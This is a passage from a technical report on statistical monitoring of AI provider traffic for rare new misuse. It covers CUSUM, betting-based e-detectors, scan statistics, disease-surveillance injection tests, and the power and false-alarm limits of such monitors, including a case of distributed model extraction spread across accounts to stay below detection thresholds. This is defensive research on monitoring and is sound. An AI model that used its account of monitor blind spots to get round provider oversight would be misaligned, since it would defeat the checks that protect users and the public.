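For this reason, statisticians usually judge a continuous monitor by two averages. The average run length is the expected time until the first alarm if nothing has changed. The detection delay is the expected time from a real change to the alarm. The daily test above has an average run length of 20 days. A designer normally sets a minimum average run length and then tries to make the delay as short as possible.

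Halme and Koivunen (2026), in *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection*, give the limit on how short the delay can be. For a long average run length γ, it is about

ln γ / I,

where I is the average evidence in one observation after the change. (Formally, I is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average logarithm of how much more probable an observation is under the new distribution than under the old one.) For a bell curve whose mean rises by δ standard deviations, I = δ²/2. Halving the rise therefore quadruples the delay. Making false alarms rarer costs much less. If the mean rises by one standard deviation a day, a tenfold increase in the average run length adds only about 4.6 days to the delay.

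Some monitors offer a stricter guarantee by limiting the probability of ever raising a false alarm. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) notes that this often makes detection slower. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, give such a guarantee for a model's error rate, using many labels from another model and a few correct ones. Their monitor tracks the average error rate since monitoring began. After a year, a rise in the error rate moves that average on the first day by only 1/366 of the rise.

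### CUSUM

The classic way to add up evidence is CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954. Let z be today's count, measured in standard deviations above normal. The running total is

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + z_t − k),

and the monitor raises an alarm when S exceeds a threshold h. The allowance k is usually half the rise the designer wants to detect. On a normal day z averages zero, so subtracting k pulls the total down. The total can't fall below zero, so a long quiet period doesn't build up a deficit that a new use would first have to make up.

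Suppose a cluster normally gets 10,000 requests a day, with a standard deviation of about 1,000 from natural variation. The new use in the running example adds 1,000 requests a day, or one standard deviation. The table shows invented but typical counts, with k = 0.5 and h = 5.

| Day of the new use | Requests | Standard deviations above normal | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,400 | 0.4 | 0 |
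| 2 | 11,900 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 10,800 | 0.8 | 1.7 |
| 4 | 11,600 | 1.6 | 2.8 |
| 5 | 9,700 | −0.3 | 2.0 |
| 6 | 12,100 | 2.1 | 3.6 |
| 7 | 11,200 | 1.2 | 4.3 |
| 8 | 10,700 | 0.7 | 4.5 |
| 9 | 11,800 | 1.8 | 5.8 |

No day is unusual by itself, and on day 5 the count is below normal, but the total passes 5 on day 9.

The software company JMP gives average run lengths for these settings and for a chart that raises an alarm whenever a single value is more than three standard deviations from normal. Both methods detect falls as well as rises.

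| Size of the change (standard deviations) | Single-value chart (average observations to an alarm) | CUSUM (average observations to an alarm) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (false alarms) | 370 | 465 |
| 0.25 | 281 | 139 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 |
| 1 | 44 | 10 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 |

CUSUM detects a change of one standard deviation about four times as fast as a single-value chart, with fewer false alarms. The single-value chart is slightly faster when the change is very large.

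A run length of 465 days is too short when monitoring 100,000 clusters. Even testing only for rises, which roughly doubles the run length, would produce more than 100 false alarms a day. To limit the total to one false alarm in 100 days, each cluster needs an average run length of ten million days. With k = 0.5, a threshold of h = 16.1 guarantees this, because the average run length is at least e^h. Once the new use begins, the total rises by about 0.5 a day, so detection takes about 32 days.

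CUSUM takes a month, which is slow, but it can detect a use that makes only 1,000 requests a day. The one-day Bonferroni test described earlier needed about 6,500 requests a day to detect a use in the same cluster with the same rate of false alarms.

This calculation assumes that each day's variation is independent of the day before. In real traffic, a busy topic often stays busy for days. One harmless week at 1.3 standard deviations above normal adds 7 × 0.8 = 5.6 to the total, enough to pass a threshold of 5, and three such weeks in a row would pass a threshold of 16.1. If the topic grows permanently by 10% for an innocent reason, CUSUM will raise an alarm just as it would for the new use.

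### Betting on a change

To use CUSUM, someone has to choose what to count. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor that learns what to count as the data arrive. It treats detection as a game in which a program bets imaginary money that the stream has changed in a particular way.

Before each new observation X_t arrives, the program chooses a scoring function f_t. The function should give high scores to observations typical of the suspected change and low scores to others. The program's return is the new observation's score minus the average score of a calibration set, a fixed sample of m normal observations Z_1, …, Z_m:

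r_t = f_t(X_t) − (1/m) Σ f_t(Z_i).

The program bets a fraction λ of its wealth, so its wealth is multiplied by 1 + λr_t, where r_t is the return per unit bet. It gains when the new observation fits its guess better than normal data do, and loses when the observation fits worse.

If the program started with one dollar and bet it from the beginning, it might lose most of it before any change happened. The monitor therefore adds a new dollar at every step. The total wealth M follows the recursion

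M_t = (1 + M_{t−1})(1 + λr_t), with M_0 = 0,

and the monitor raises an alarm when M reaches a threshold 1/α. Suppose λ is 0.5, the value Zhou and colleagues used, and the threshold is 300. If every return is 0.3, each step multiplies the wealth by 1.15, and the total passes 300 after 27 observations. If every return is zero, the wealth grows only by the added dollars and reaches 300 after 300 observations.

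The second case also explains the false alarm guarantee. If nothing has changed and the bets are fair, the bets make no profit on average, so the program's expected wealth at any stopping time is at most the expected number of dollars added, one per step. At the alarm, the wealth is at least 1/α. The expected number of steps to an alarm, called the average run length, is therefore at least 1/α.

Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022) developed the general theory behind this argument in *E-detectors*. An e-detector is any non-negative running score whose expected value, when nothing has changed, is at most the expected time it has run. Taking the largest of the separate bets instead of their sum gives a version of CUSUM.

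### Why the program may keep changing its guess

SHIFT, described earlier, searches one part of the data and tests on another, so that a chance difference found in the search doesn't count as evidence.

The betting monitor gets the same protection because it must choose its scoring function before it sees the next observation. If nothing has changed, that observation comes from the same distribution as normal data, so the expected return is zero whichever function the monitor chose. After the bet, the monitor can train on the observation to improve its next guess.

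The bets are exactly fair only if the monitor subtracts the true average score of normal data. Nobody knows that average, so Zhou and colleagues estimate it from the calibration set. They prove that the average run length is at least 1/α in the limit as the calibration set grows. In simulations with run-length targets of up to 10,000 observations, 30 calibration examples were enough. The run length fell short only when the simulation used ten examples and the highest target.

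The program also has to choose its functions without using the calibration set. Otherwise, it could pick one that happens to score low there and win its bets even when the stream has not changed. If a language model does the scoring, that model must stay fixed, because a provider that switches to a new version without notice could change the scores even if the traffic is the same.

### Sensitivity and breadth

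A monitor with a fixed measure has to trade sensitivity against breadth. If it tracks only the number of questions about one topic, it can detect a small rise in that topic but will miss most other changes. Measuring distance from the average embedding lets it respond to many kinds of change, but the change has to be larger.

Halme and Koivunen describe this cost in a formula. When a change could affect any of K numbers by unknown amounts, ln γ in the limit on the delay becomes roughly

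ln γ + (K/2) ln ln γ.

With an average run length of 1,000, the first term is 6.9. The second term is about 1 if only one number can change, but about 371 if all 384 numbers in a typical small text embedding can change. The formula applies to very long run lengths, so these figures only indicate the scale of the problem.

A monitor that assumes a change affects only a few of the numbers can avoid much of this disadvantage if the assumption is right. Halme and Koivunen simulated 100 data streams and found that methods designed for sparse changes were fastest when only one stream changed. As a change of the same total strength was spread over more streams, these methods lost their advantage and a method suited to broad changes became more competitive.

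Zhou and colleagues try to get both by starting broad and narrowing the search as evidence comes in. Their simplest program finds the date that best divides past observations into two groups with different average embeddings, then trains a classifier to tell the groups apart. The classifier's output is the next scoring function.

A second program uses concepts that a language model proposes. The model writes key phrases for each observation, and an algorithm groups the phrases into topics and finds the topics whose frequency has changed most. The language model turns these topics into yes-or-no questions and answers them for every observation. The program then bets on at most four of the questions. An ensemble averages the wealth of the two programs, which keeps the false alarm guarantee because an average of e-detectors is also an e-detector.

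### Reviews, birds and clinical notes

Zhou and colleagues compared these programs with monitors that use a fixed measure. One fixed monitor measured distance from the average embedding. Another had a written description of the true change, and a third had a description of an unrelated change. Each stream of reviews or photographs had 50 normal observations followed by 300 from after the change. Each clinical stream had 100 normal observations followed by 150 from after the change.

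| Data | Change | Fastest monitors |
|---|---|---|
| Restaurant reviews | Mentions of ambiance rose from 52% to 88% | Language-model concepts, then the ensemble |
| Bird photographs | Yellow bills rose from 17% to 64% | The ensemble, then language-model concepts |
| Bird photographs | White crowns rose from 30% to 95% | The ensemble, then language-model concepts, with all adaptive monitors close together |
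| Clinical notes | An update to the note-writing system | The ensemble and embeddings |

On the reviews, the concept program was only slightly slower than an ideal monitor given the true difference between the average embeddings. It soon arrived at questions such as "Does the review mention ambiance or atmosphere of the restaurant?" The concepts helped with sparse changes because a change in ambiance directly affects the answer to that question, while in an embedding it is mixed with differences in food, length and writing style.

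The fixed monitor with a description of the true change was surprisingly slow to detect that change in the reviews. Its designers knew that ambiance would become more common, but the direction between the embeddings of two short descriptions didn't match the actual change well. A provider that knows which danger it wants to find could make the same mistake.

The clinical data came from a system at the University of California, San Francisco, that drafts notes from rheumatology appointments. Each observation was the set of edits a doctor made to a draft. The supplier updated its model in February 2026 and disclosed little beyond the date. All the adaptive monitors detected the change much faster than the fixed ones, but the concept program was slower than the one using embeddings. The update altered the structure and length of the drafts as a whole, so the evidence was spread over many features.

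Staff still found the concepts more useful for deciding what to do. In one stream, for example, the share of drafts that the language model judged to contain unnecessary non-clinical information fell from 93% to 60%. Doctors had also reported less unnecessary text. But Zhou and colleagues warn that a concept may only be correlated with the real cause of a change, so an expert has to interpret it.

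None of the three experiments includes ordinary drift, because the researchers drew the normal observations at random from a fixed pool. In live traffic, the programs would also learn to bet on changes caused by news events and school holidays. Those changes are real, so the guarantee doesn't limit how often they cause alarms.

### Betting on one request in a million

The smallest controlled change, 36 percentage points, is 360,000 times the prevalence of the new use in the running example. A stream of 300 requests would have a 0.03% chance of containing any requests from that use.

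The small calibration set would also fail with a use this rare. Suppose the program scores a request 1 if it belongs to the cluster of 10,000 requests a day and 0 otherwise. The true average score in normal traffic is one in 100,000, but 30 calibration examples will almost certainly give an average of zero. Every ordinary request in the cluster then multiplies the wealth by 1.5, and no other request reduces it. With a threshold meant to give an average run length of one day's traffic, or a billion requests, the monitor would raise a false alarm after about two million requests, or roughly three minutes.

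The provider has enough past traffic to measure the average far more accurately. But the fraction of 0.5 would then be too high, and the program would lose money even after the new use began. The best fraction is 0.1, the relative growth of the cluster. With that fraction, and if counting noise were the only variation, the program could detect the new use in about half a day at an average run length of 100 days. With natural variation of 10%, however, an ordinary busy day would produce the same winnings. Betting on daily totals would be safer because it can allow for that variation, but detection would take weeks, as with CUSUM.

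Language-model concepts are also expensive at this scale. The median review stream cost $2.26 for at most 350 observations plus the calibration set. At that rate, a billion requests would cost around $6 million. The method is better suited to a small pool where the new use is common. In the earlier example of 20 linked accounts, half of the 2,000 daily requests belonged to the new use, a share similar to those in the experiments.

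A provider that runs a separate monitor for every cluster must also limit errors across all of them. *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection* (Dandapanthula and Ramdas, 2025) shows that the usual false discovery rate can't be used for this when the monitors have a finite average run length. Even if no cluster ever changes, one of these monitors will eventually raise an alarm, and that alarm will be false. If the provider reports at that moment, its false discovery rate is 100%, however long the alarm took to come.

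They propose a measure called error over patience, which is the error rate divided by the expected monitoring time. A provider that wants at most 10% false discoveries over an expected 100 days would set the limit at 0.1% per day. Their procedure runs an e-detector for each stream and lowers the threshold when several streams show strong evidence. With 100,000 clusters and that limit, reporting one cluster requires a wealth of 100 million, while reporting 50 requires a wealth of two million in each. In their simulations with fixed times of change, the procedure reported more true changes, and sooner, than a version of CUSUM adjusted for monitoring time.

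### Signals that miss a change in the mix

Adding up evidence helps only if the signal responds to the change. Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested this in *SHIFT-JEV* on language models that choose from a fixed list of options, such as the topic of a news article or the purpose of a customer's message. Each simulated stream had 200 normal items followed by 200 drawn partly or entirely from a changed source. The researchers set each alarm threshold so that at most 5% of simulated unchanged streams would cause a false alarm.

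The table shows the share of streams in which each detector found the change when all later items came from the changed source. The two figures in each cell are for a smaller and a larger model.

| Detector | New classes | Change in the mix of known classes |
|---|---|---|
| CUSUM on the model's highest probability | 98%, 94% | 0%, 0% |
| CUSUM on distance from normal embeddings | 98%, 98% | 0%, 0% |
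| Chi-squared test on predicted classes | 94%, 98% | 95%, 99% |

Even when half the later items came from the changed source, the two CUSUM detectors found at most 1% of changes in the mix of topics. In these streams some news topics had become much more common than others, but each article still looked normal and the model was as confident as before, so CUSUM had no evidence to add up. The chi-squared test worked because it compared the number of predictions in each class with the normal numbers, much as RankShift does. It detected the change after about 36 items on average.

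CUSUM detected none of the new classes when it tracked entropy, a measure of the model's confidence based on how evenly it spreads its probability over the options. The chi-squared test raised false alarms in 6% and 10% of fresh unchanged streams, above the 5% target.

Growth in an existing use changes the mix of traffic, so a provider has to accumulate counts for each class of use as well as signs of unfamiliarity. To detect a use that makes up one millionth of traffic, the classes must be far narrower than news topics.

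### A 4% fall that one measurement missed

Pinterest, an image-sharing service, runs hundreds of experiments at once. In each, one group of users gets a changed version of the product and another doesn't. Xu, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) describe in *Calibrate Globally, Measure Everywhere* how they measure the share of each group's views that goes to certain kinds of content.

A language model can label a sample of content accurately, but labelling a new sample for every group every day would cost too much. The researchers instead divide a cheaper model's scores into ranges. They use one labelled sample of all traffic to estimate what share of the content in each range belongs to the category. They then count each group's views in each range and multiply the counts by those shares, which gives a daily estimate without new labels.

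One experiment targeted a small part of a category. In a single measurement with the language model, the category made up 3.83% of views in the unchanged group and 3.67% in the other, a difference that could easily have been chance (p ≈ 0.31). With the cheaper method, the average difference was also 0.16 percentage points, a relative fall of 4.2%, but the daily differences were consistently negative. A sign test, which counts the days with positive and negative differences, gave a p-value below 0.001. If nothing had changed, each day would be as likely to show a rise as a fall, and even 11 falls in 11 days would give a two-sided p-value of about 0.001.

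The daily comparison works partly because both groups use the same estimated shares. An error in those shares makes both groups' levels wrong but mostly cancels out of the difference. Xu and colleagues checked the sign test on an experiment that only altered an icon and found no significant change in either of two categories.

That check covers only one experiment, and the days are not fully independent, because many of the same people appear in a group day after day. If one group happened to contain slightly more people who like the category, the difference could have the same sign every day even if there were no real effect. The dashboard also recalculates its result daily, so anyone who waits for the first significant p-value faces the same repeated-testing problem that average run lengths are meant to address.

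The fall was 1,600 times the prevalence of the new use in the running example. Pinterest also had an advantage that an AI provider usually lacks, because it compared two groups on the same days. A news event affects both groups, so it largely cancels out of the difference. A provider comparing this month with last month has no second group exposed to the same events, but it could create one by giving a new model to a random half of its users first. If the new model made a dangerous use possible, requests for that use would rise only in that half. The comparison would not help with a use that was also possible with the old model.

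## Injected outbreaks in disease surveillance and their use for AI traffic

A provider can calculate roughly how small a use it might detect, but the calculation leaves out the effects of poor summaries, badly formed clusters and tired reviewers. An injection test of the whole system includes these effects. Public health researchers have run such tests for more than twenty years because they want early warning of attacks that have almost never happened.

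Many health agencies run syndromic surveillance, which means counting symptoms such as coughs or diarrhoea in medical records before doctors have made a diagnosis. *Measuring Outbreak-Detection Performance By Using Controlled Feature Set Simulations*, by Mandl, Reis and Cassa, describes how to test such a system by adding simulated outbreaks of varying size, duration and shape to real records, where ordinary illness supplies the noise. The sizes should range from near zero to at least twice the standard deviation of the system's daily forecasting error. For a hospital with 140 visits a day and a standard deviation of 20 visits, the simulated outbreaks would add 0 to 40 visits a day. Running the system on the same records with nothing added gives the false alarm rate.

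### A simulated anthrax release

*Simulated Anthrax Attacks and Syndromic Surveillance* (Nordin, Goodman and colleagues, 2005) tested a working system in Minnesota. The baseline was a year of visits for respiratory symptoms at 20 clinics, which served about 250,000 patients, or 9% of the Minneapolis–St. Paul area's population. Two and a half years of earlier records gave the expected number of visits for each day and postcode.

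The researchers simulated a release of anthrax spores into the ventilation system of the Mall of America. The simulated patients lived where the mall's visitors live, and the timing of their doctor visits was based on an accidental release at Sverdlovsk in the Soviet Union in 1979, with visits peaking on the ninth day. They tried eight infection rates, from 4% to 100% of the day's visitors. For each rate, they simulated 1,000 attacks on random dates and ran the detector on each of the following ten days.

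With a threshold that allowed one false alarm every three months on average, the system detected all 1,000 attacks at an infection rate of 40%, a quarter of them by day 6 and all by day 8. It detected 926 at a rate of 20% and 57 at a rate of 4%. With one false alarm every two years, it detected 845 at 20% and 7 at 4%. At one false alarm every three months, an attack therefore had to infect a little under 20% of visitors for the system to detect it 90% of the time.

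The 57 detections at the lowest rate are probably worthless, because if false alarms come once every three months, about one ten-day period in nine will contain one even without an injected outbreak.

Power also depended on the date. At an infection rate of 16%, the system detected 87% of attacks in summer and 53% of those in winter, when more people have coughs. It detected every attack that began on a Saturday or Sunday but only 35% of those that began on a Tuesday. Attacks were easiest to detect if they peaked on a weekend, when most of the clinics were closed and there were few ordinary visits.

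Nordin and colleagues also estimated detection times for a system covering 36% of the population. An infection rate of 10% at this coverage gave the same detection times as a rate of 40% at 9% coverage. This suggests that they multiplied the simulated visits by four but left the ordinary visits unchanged. A real expansion would increase both, so detection times would improve less than they estimated.

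### How a scan statistic searches overlapping groups

The Minnesota detector was a scan statistic, which searches for an outbreak whose place, size and starting date are unknown. *A Space–Time Permutation Scan Statistic for Disease Outbreak Detection* (Kulldorff, Heffernan and colleagues, 2005) explains a version that needs only the date and place of each case.

On a map with time as the third dimension, a cylinder covers a circle of neighbouring postcodes for the last few days. The program centres a circle on each postcode, widens it step by step, and tries every duration from one to seven days. This gives thousands or even millions of overlapping cylinders.

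The program compares the number of cases in each cylinder, c, with the number expected, μ. For one postcode on one day, the expected number is the postcode's share of all cases multiplied by the day's total. A busy day across the whole city therefore doesn't raise an alarm. If C is the total number of cases, the score for a cylinder with more cases than expected is

(c / μ)^c × ((C − c) / (C − μ))^(C − c).

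Each cylinder's score is roughly how many times more probable the counts are if that cylinder has its own, higher rate. The program keeps the cylinder with the highest score.

With so many cylinders, some will score highly by chance. To allow for this, the program shuffles the dates among the cases 999 times, each time repeating the whole search and recording the highest score. If the highest score from the real data ranks R-th among all 1,000 scores, the p-value is R / 1,000. Each shuffled dataset goes through the same search, so the p-value needs no further correction for the number of cylinders.

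In February 2002, 17 postcodes in New York had 63 emergency visits for diarrhoea in two days, when the program expected 34.7. A single cylinder picked in advance would show such an excess by chance roughly 1 time in 100,000. After allowing for the search, Kulldorff and colleagues found that a signal this strong would occur by chance once in 5.5 years of daily analyses, or about 1 in 2,000 per day. Searching therefore made a chance signal about 50 times as likely, as running 50 separate tests would. This increase is far smaller than the number of cylinders because overlapping cylinders share many cases. Diarrhoea rose sharply across the city immediately afterwards, probably because of rotavirus.

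An AI provider could replace the postcodes with narrow clusters of requests, and the circles with groups of clusters that lie close together in the embedding space, so it would not have to choose one cluster size beforehand. In the earlier case, the 1,000 daily requests fall evenly into 20 clusters of 10,000, and the rise in one cluster on one day is half a standard deviation of counting noise. If those clusters are neighbours, the provider could count all 20 together over seven days, and the rise would be 5.9 standard deviations.

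Shuffling individual cases assumes that they arrive independently, so natural variation would make this test unreliable for AI traffic, as it does other tests on counts. Even in New York, more days had low p-values than chance would produce. Missing data from hospitals also caused strong false signals at first, and gaps in a provider's logs could do the same.

Kulldorff, Zhang and colleagues found in *Benchmark Data and Power Calculations for Evaluating Disease Outbreak Detection Methods* that a test on the city's total was considerably better than a scan at detecting citywide outbreaks, though it performed badly on local ones.

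### Small outbreaks in New York

Mathes, Lall and colleagues tested ten detectors for New York's health department in *Evaluating and implementing temporal, spatial, and spatio-temporal methods for outbreak detection* (2017), using outbreaks much smaller than an anthrax attack on a shopping centre would cause. They made 300 copies of two years of real emergency visit data and added one citywide outbreak to each. For diarrhoea, which averaged 144 visits a day, the outbreaks added 6 visits a day on average and 86 at most.

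Some outbreaks lasted a single day, some rose and fell over 3 to 15 days, like food poisoning from one source, and some spread from person to person over 15 to 32 days. The table shows the shares of single-day and person-to-person outbreaks that each citywide detector found at a false alarm rate of 5% per day. The three figures in each cell are for small, medium and large outbreaks.

| Detector | What it compares today's count with | One-day outbreaks found | Spreading outbreaks found |
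|---|---|---|---|
| Holt-Winters | A forecast that gives recent days more weight | 30%, 65%, 95% | 45%, 55%, 65% |
| ARIMA | A forecast from recent counts and forecasting errors | 20%, 55%, 95% | 45%, 40%, 55% |
| Modified C2 | The average of the past week | 20%, 55%, 75% | 40%, 30%, 50% |
| Regression | A trend with weekday and holiday effects | 0%, 45%, 75% | 15%, 25%, 35% |
| Temporal scan | The past 14 days | 5%, 20%, 35% | 25%, 45%, 55% |
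| CUSUM | The same regression, with errors added up over time | 0%, 0%, 10% | 20%, 5%, 15% |

The results in the last column look better than they are because a detector can succeed by luck. Mathes and colleagues counted an outbreak as found if there was an alarm on any of its days. With a 5% chance of a false alarm each day, and if the days are independent, false alarms alone would "find" 54% of outbreaks that last 15 days and 81% of those that last 32. The results for spreading outbreaks are therefore no evidence of detection. False alarms would find only about 5% of one-day outbreaks.

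In the paper's headline result, Holt-Winters, the best method, found 19% of all the outbreaks. This is lower than every figure for that method in the paper's breakdown, so the overall figure and the breakdown must be based on different ways of counting detections.

At the same false alarm rate, the best of four spatial methods found only 3% of outbreaks confined to a few postcodes, and the scan statistic that shuffles dates found none. These outbreaks added about two visits a day to postcodes that averaged four visits a day, with a standard deviation of five. Precision was below 7% for all ten detectors, partly because the real records contained unknown outbreaks and the test counted alarms for those as false.

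A detector can also look fast because a false alarm happens to coincide with an outbreak. Buckeridge, Owens and colleagues (2006), in *Evaluating Detection of an Inhalational Anthrax Outbreak*, added 3,000 simulated outbreaks to clinic records from Norfolk, Virginia, and compared how soon surveillance and ordinary diagnosis by blood test detected them. With one false alarm every ten days, surveillance was first in 51% to 59% of outbreaks, and its average lead across all outbreaks was about a day. With one false alarm every 40 days, it was first in 19% to 28%, and the average lead was eight hours. But at the higher false alarm rate, about a tenth of the detections came on the day of the release, before the victims would have had symptoms, which is the share that false alarms alone would produce at 10% per day.

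A test can remove most of this luck by running the detector on the same days with and without the outbreak, and counting only the alarms that appear with the outbreak but not without it.

### A test on real chatbot conversations

Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, used this paired design on WildChat, a public log of real chatbot conversations. The injected group was 50 accounts trying to copy a model. Each replaced an ordinary account and sent a typical number of requests, so only the similarity among the injected accounts could reveal them.

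The table gives the share of 24 weeks in which each of two detectors found the group. The first, Khilar's own, looks for a set of accounts that concentrate on the same subject. The second is the MMD test on windows of traffic from the earlier extraction experiment. Khilar set both to a false alarm rate of 1%.

| Source of the injected requests | Khilar's detector | MMD |
|---|---|---|
| Generated maths problems | 93% | 60% |
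| Generated programming tasks | 62% | 32% |
| Generated requests on many subjects | 1% | 1% |
| Real requests from one narrow cluster | 12% | 27% |
| Random real requests | 1% | 1% |
| False alarms when nothing was injected | 0.7% | 11.6% |

MMD's false alarm rate is the most useful number here for a provider. The rate was well below its target in Liu and colleagues' tests, where the ordinary traffic came mostly from research datasets, but almost 12 times the target on real conversations that changed from week to week.

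The injected accounts were also common, making up 14% to 50% of the accounts in each window. When Khilar reduced their share to 2.5% or less, no detector had both a reliable false alarm rate and useful power. The published evidence therefore stops at a share about 25,000 times higher than one in a million, although 2.5% is a share of accounts and one in a million is a share of requests.

### An injection test for AI traffic

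A provider could run the same kind of test on its own system. It would first need a plausible new use that is absent from its traffic, such as writing references from invented landlords to support rental applications. This would be a fairly demanding test because each request looks much like a request for an ordinary letter.

Staff and several language models then write a few thousand such requests in different languages and lengths, placing some in the middle of longer conversations. The provider also has to decide how many accounts send them, since that affects any monitor that counts or links accounts.

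Next, the provider adds the requests to real traffic that was not used to design the system or set its thresholds. In the running example, it might add 500, 1,000, 1,500, 2,000 and 5,000 requests a day to a billion. It has to add them as raw conversations. Mandl and colleagues point out that researchers who add cases directly to the daily counts skip the stage at which the system may misclassify a patient. For a tool like Clio, the equivalent mistake would be to add ready-made summaries.

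The growth rate needs to vary too. In *Simulation of Legionnaires' disease prospective spatiotemporal cluster detection, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, USA*, a scan statistic found one simulated outbreak within days and a slower one within weeks, but missed a third that was small and grew slowly. Slow growth can also mean more harm before detection. A use that starts at 100 requests a day and is detected at 1,600 a day will have produced about 14,000 requests by then if its daily volume doubles every week, and about 64,000 if it doubles every 30 days.

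The whole system then runs as usual, including the sampling and the human review. Reviewers shouldn't know which days contain an injection, and most days should contain none, so that reviewers don't start looking for one. The provider also repeats every run without the injection. Staff should read the alarms from these repeat runs before counting them as false, because the real traffic may contain a new use.

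The final step is to plot power against prevalence. The table shows an invented but realistic case. As in the Clio calculation, the system samples ten million conversations a day, and a reviewer needs ten examples to recognise the use. When the sample contains ten, they form a distinct cluster 90% of the time, and the reviewer notices that cluster 80% of the time, so both later stages succeed in 72% of cases.

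| Injected requests per day | Prevalence | Chance of at least ten in the sample | Power of the whole system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.5 in a million | 3% | 2% |
| 1,000 | 1 in a million | 54% | 39% |
| 1,500 | 1.5 in a million | 93% | 67% |
| 2,000 | 2 in a million | 99.5% | 72% |
| 5,000 | 5 in a million | 100% | 72% |

If sampling were the only source of misses, this system's minimum detectable prevalence would be about 1.4 in a million at 90% power. But its power never reaches 90% in this range, and a larger sample wouldn't help, because the remaining misses come from the clustering and the reviewers. If the provider improved those stages until they succeeded 95% of the time, the minimum would be about 1.6 in a million. A report of the minimum should also give the detection delay (one day here) and the false alarm rate.

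The test can be much simpler for a filter that scores each request separately. The provider can measure the filter's detection rate on many injected requests and its false alarm rate on ordinary ones, then calculate how it would perform at any prevalence. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) compares this with discarding attacks until they make up only 2% of the test data. Discarding them made the uncertainty interval for one detector's performance 2.46 times as wide, roughly the effect of having a sixth of the data. The calculation doesn't work for clustering, because whether a request ends up in a recognisable cluster depends on how many similar requests are present.

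### How many injections the test needs

If a system detects 59 injections out of 59, the provider can say with 95% confidence that its power is at least 95%. If the true power were exactly 95%, the chance of detecting all 59 would be 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%, and a lower power would make it even smaller. If the system misses one injection, the provider needs 93 injections to support the same claim. To show a power of at least 90%, the provider needs 29 injections without a miss.

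Small tests therefore provide weaker evidence than their percentages suggest. The percentages for one-day outbreaks in New York are all multiples of five, which implies about 20 outbreaks in each group. Detecting 19 of 20 gives a rate of 95%, but this supports only the claim that power is at least 78%.

The same arithmetic applies to false alarms. If a system raises none in 50 quiet days, its daily rate could be as high as 5.8%, because at that rate it would have a 5% chance of raising no false alarms in that time. To show that the rate is at most one false alarm in 100 days, the provider needs 299 quiet days without one.

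All of these figures assume independent trials. Khilar's data included 960 windows without a false alarm, which would put the false alarm rate below about 0.3% if the windows were independent. But they came from only 24 weeks, and windows from the same week share news and users. Khilar counts weeks instead and gives an upper limit of about 12%.

Injections have the same problem. Adding the landlord requests on 59 different days would show how well the system detects that one use. To learn how well it detects new uses in general, the provider would need to inject 59 different uses, and the result would apply only to uses like the ones its staff thought of.

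With 59 uses at five prevalences, the provider needs 295 runs. At the 2024 prices given for Clio, running all of them from scratch, each on ten million conversations, would cost about $1.4 million. Most of that cost is for summaries, but the ordinary conversations need summarising only once, so repeating just the later stages would bring the total down to about $117,000, plus the reviewers' time. Putting all 59 uses into one day's traffic would cost even less, and at the running example's prevalence they would together make up only 59 requests in a million. But reviewers would see an unnatural number of oddities in one day, and all 59 results would depend on that day's traffic.

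### Whether injected requests are too easy to find

The usual objection to such tests is that invented requests resemble one another more than real ones do. A language model asked for 1,000 examples tends to reuse the same names, phrases and structure, so a detector may flag the examples because of this repetition rather than because of the new use.

*AgentDrift* (2026), a collection of simulated attacks on AI agents, reports that 99.7% of its injected texts are unique, yet 28.9% of them mention an address at the same made-up internet domain. A detector could do well on these by learning the domain name. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) used one language model to write the agents' replies in their test conversations and, in part of the benchmark, to simulate the software the agents used. They warn that benchmark results probably overstate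 real safety, because real attackers can be more inventive.

Khilar's results suggest how large the effect can be. The same detector found generated maths problems in 93% of weeks and a narrow cluster of real requests in 12%. Machine writing doesn't fully explain this difference, because in another run the detector found maths problems written by people more often (94%) than generated ones (79%), and it missed generated requests that covered many subjects. It detected the accounts mostly because they kept so narrowly to one subject. Injected requests should therefore be as varied in subject as the real use would be, which is harder to arrange than varied wording.

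If several independent models generate the requests, the provider can tune its system on the output of some and test it on the output of the others, so that learning one model's style doesn't improve the test result. If power differs a lot between models, the lowest figure is the safest to rely on.

A better method is to inject real requests from a past case of misuse that the system has never processed. Their wording, accounts and timing are all real. If there are too many, the provider can keep a random selection of accounts, which preserves how often each person comes back. However, a provider mostly knows about misuse it managed to detect, so these cases are probably easier to detect than average. Cases that came to light through the police, journalists or another company are a fairer test.

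The provider can also make an old use look new by deleting it from the reference window and leaving it in the current one. All of the current traffic is then real, including the use's day-to-day variation. The provider has to rebuild everything it derived from the old traffic, such as cluster centres, thresholds and lists of known topics.

The classifier also has to find nearly all the old requests. If it misses even a tenth of them, a monitor that measures distance from past requests could fail the test even though it would have detected a truly new use. A monitor that compares counts would be affected much less.

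## Network intrusion detection and the cost of false alarms

An injection test measures a detector's power and false alarm rate, but reviewers also need to know what fraction of the alarms will be correct, which depends on how rare the target is. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) covers this calculation for network security, where software scans computer logs for signs of a break-in. When break-ins are rare, the false alarm rate limits a detector's usefulness far more than its ability to recognise attacks does.

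### Precision from Bayes' rule

Axelsson starts with a medical test that is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy ones. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because the healthy people who test positive far outnumber the sick. People tend to overlook this, a mistake psychologists call the base-rate fallacy.

Write ρ for the prevalence of the target, d for the share of target requests that the detector flags, and f for its false alarm rate per request. By Bayes' rule,

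precision = ρd / (ρd + (1 − ρ)f).

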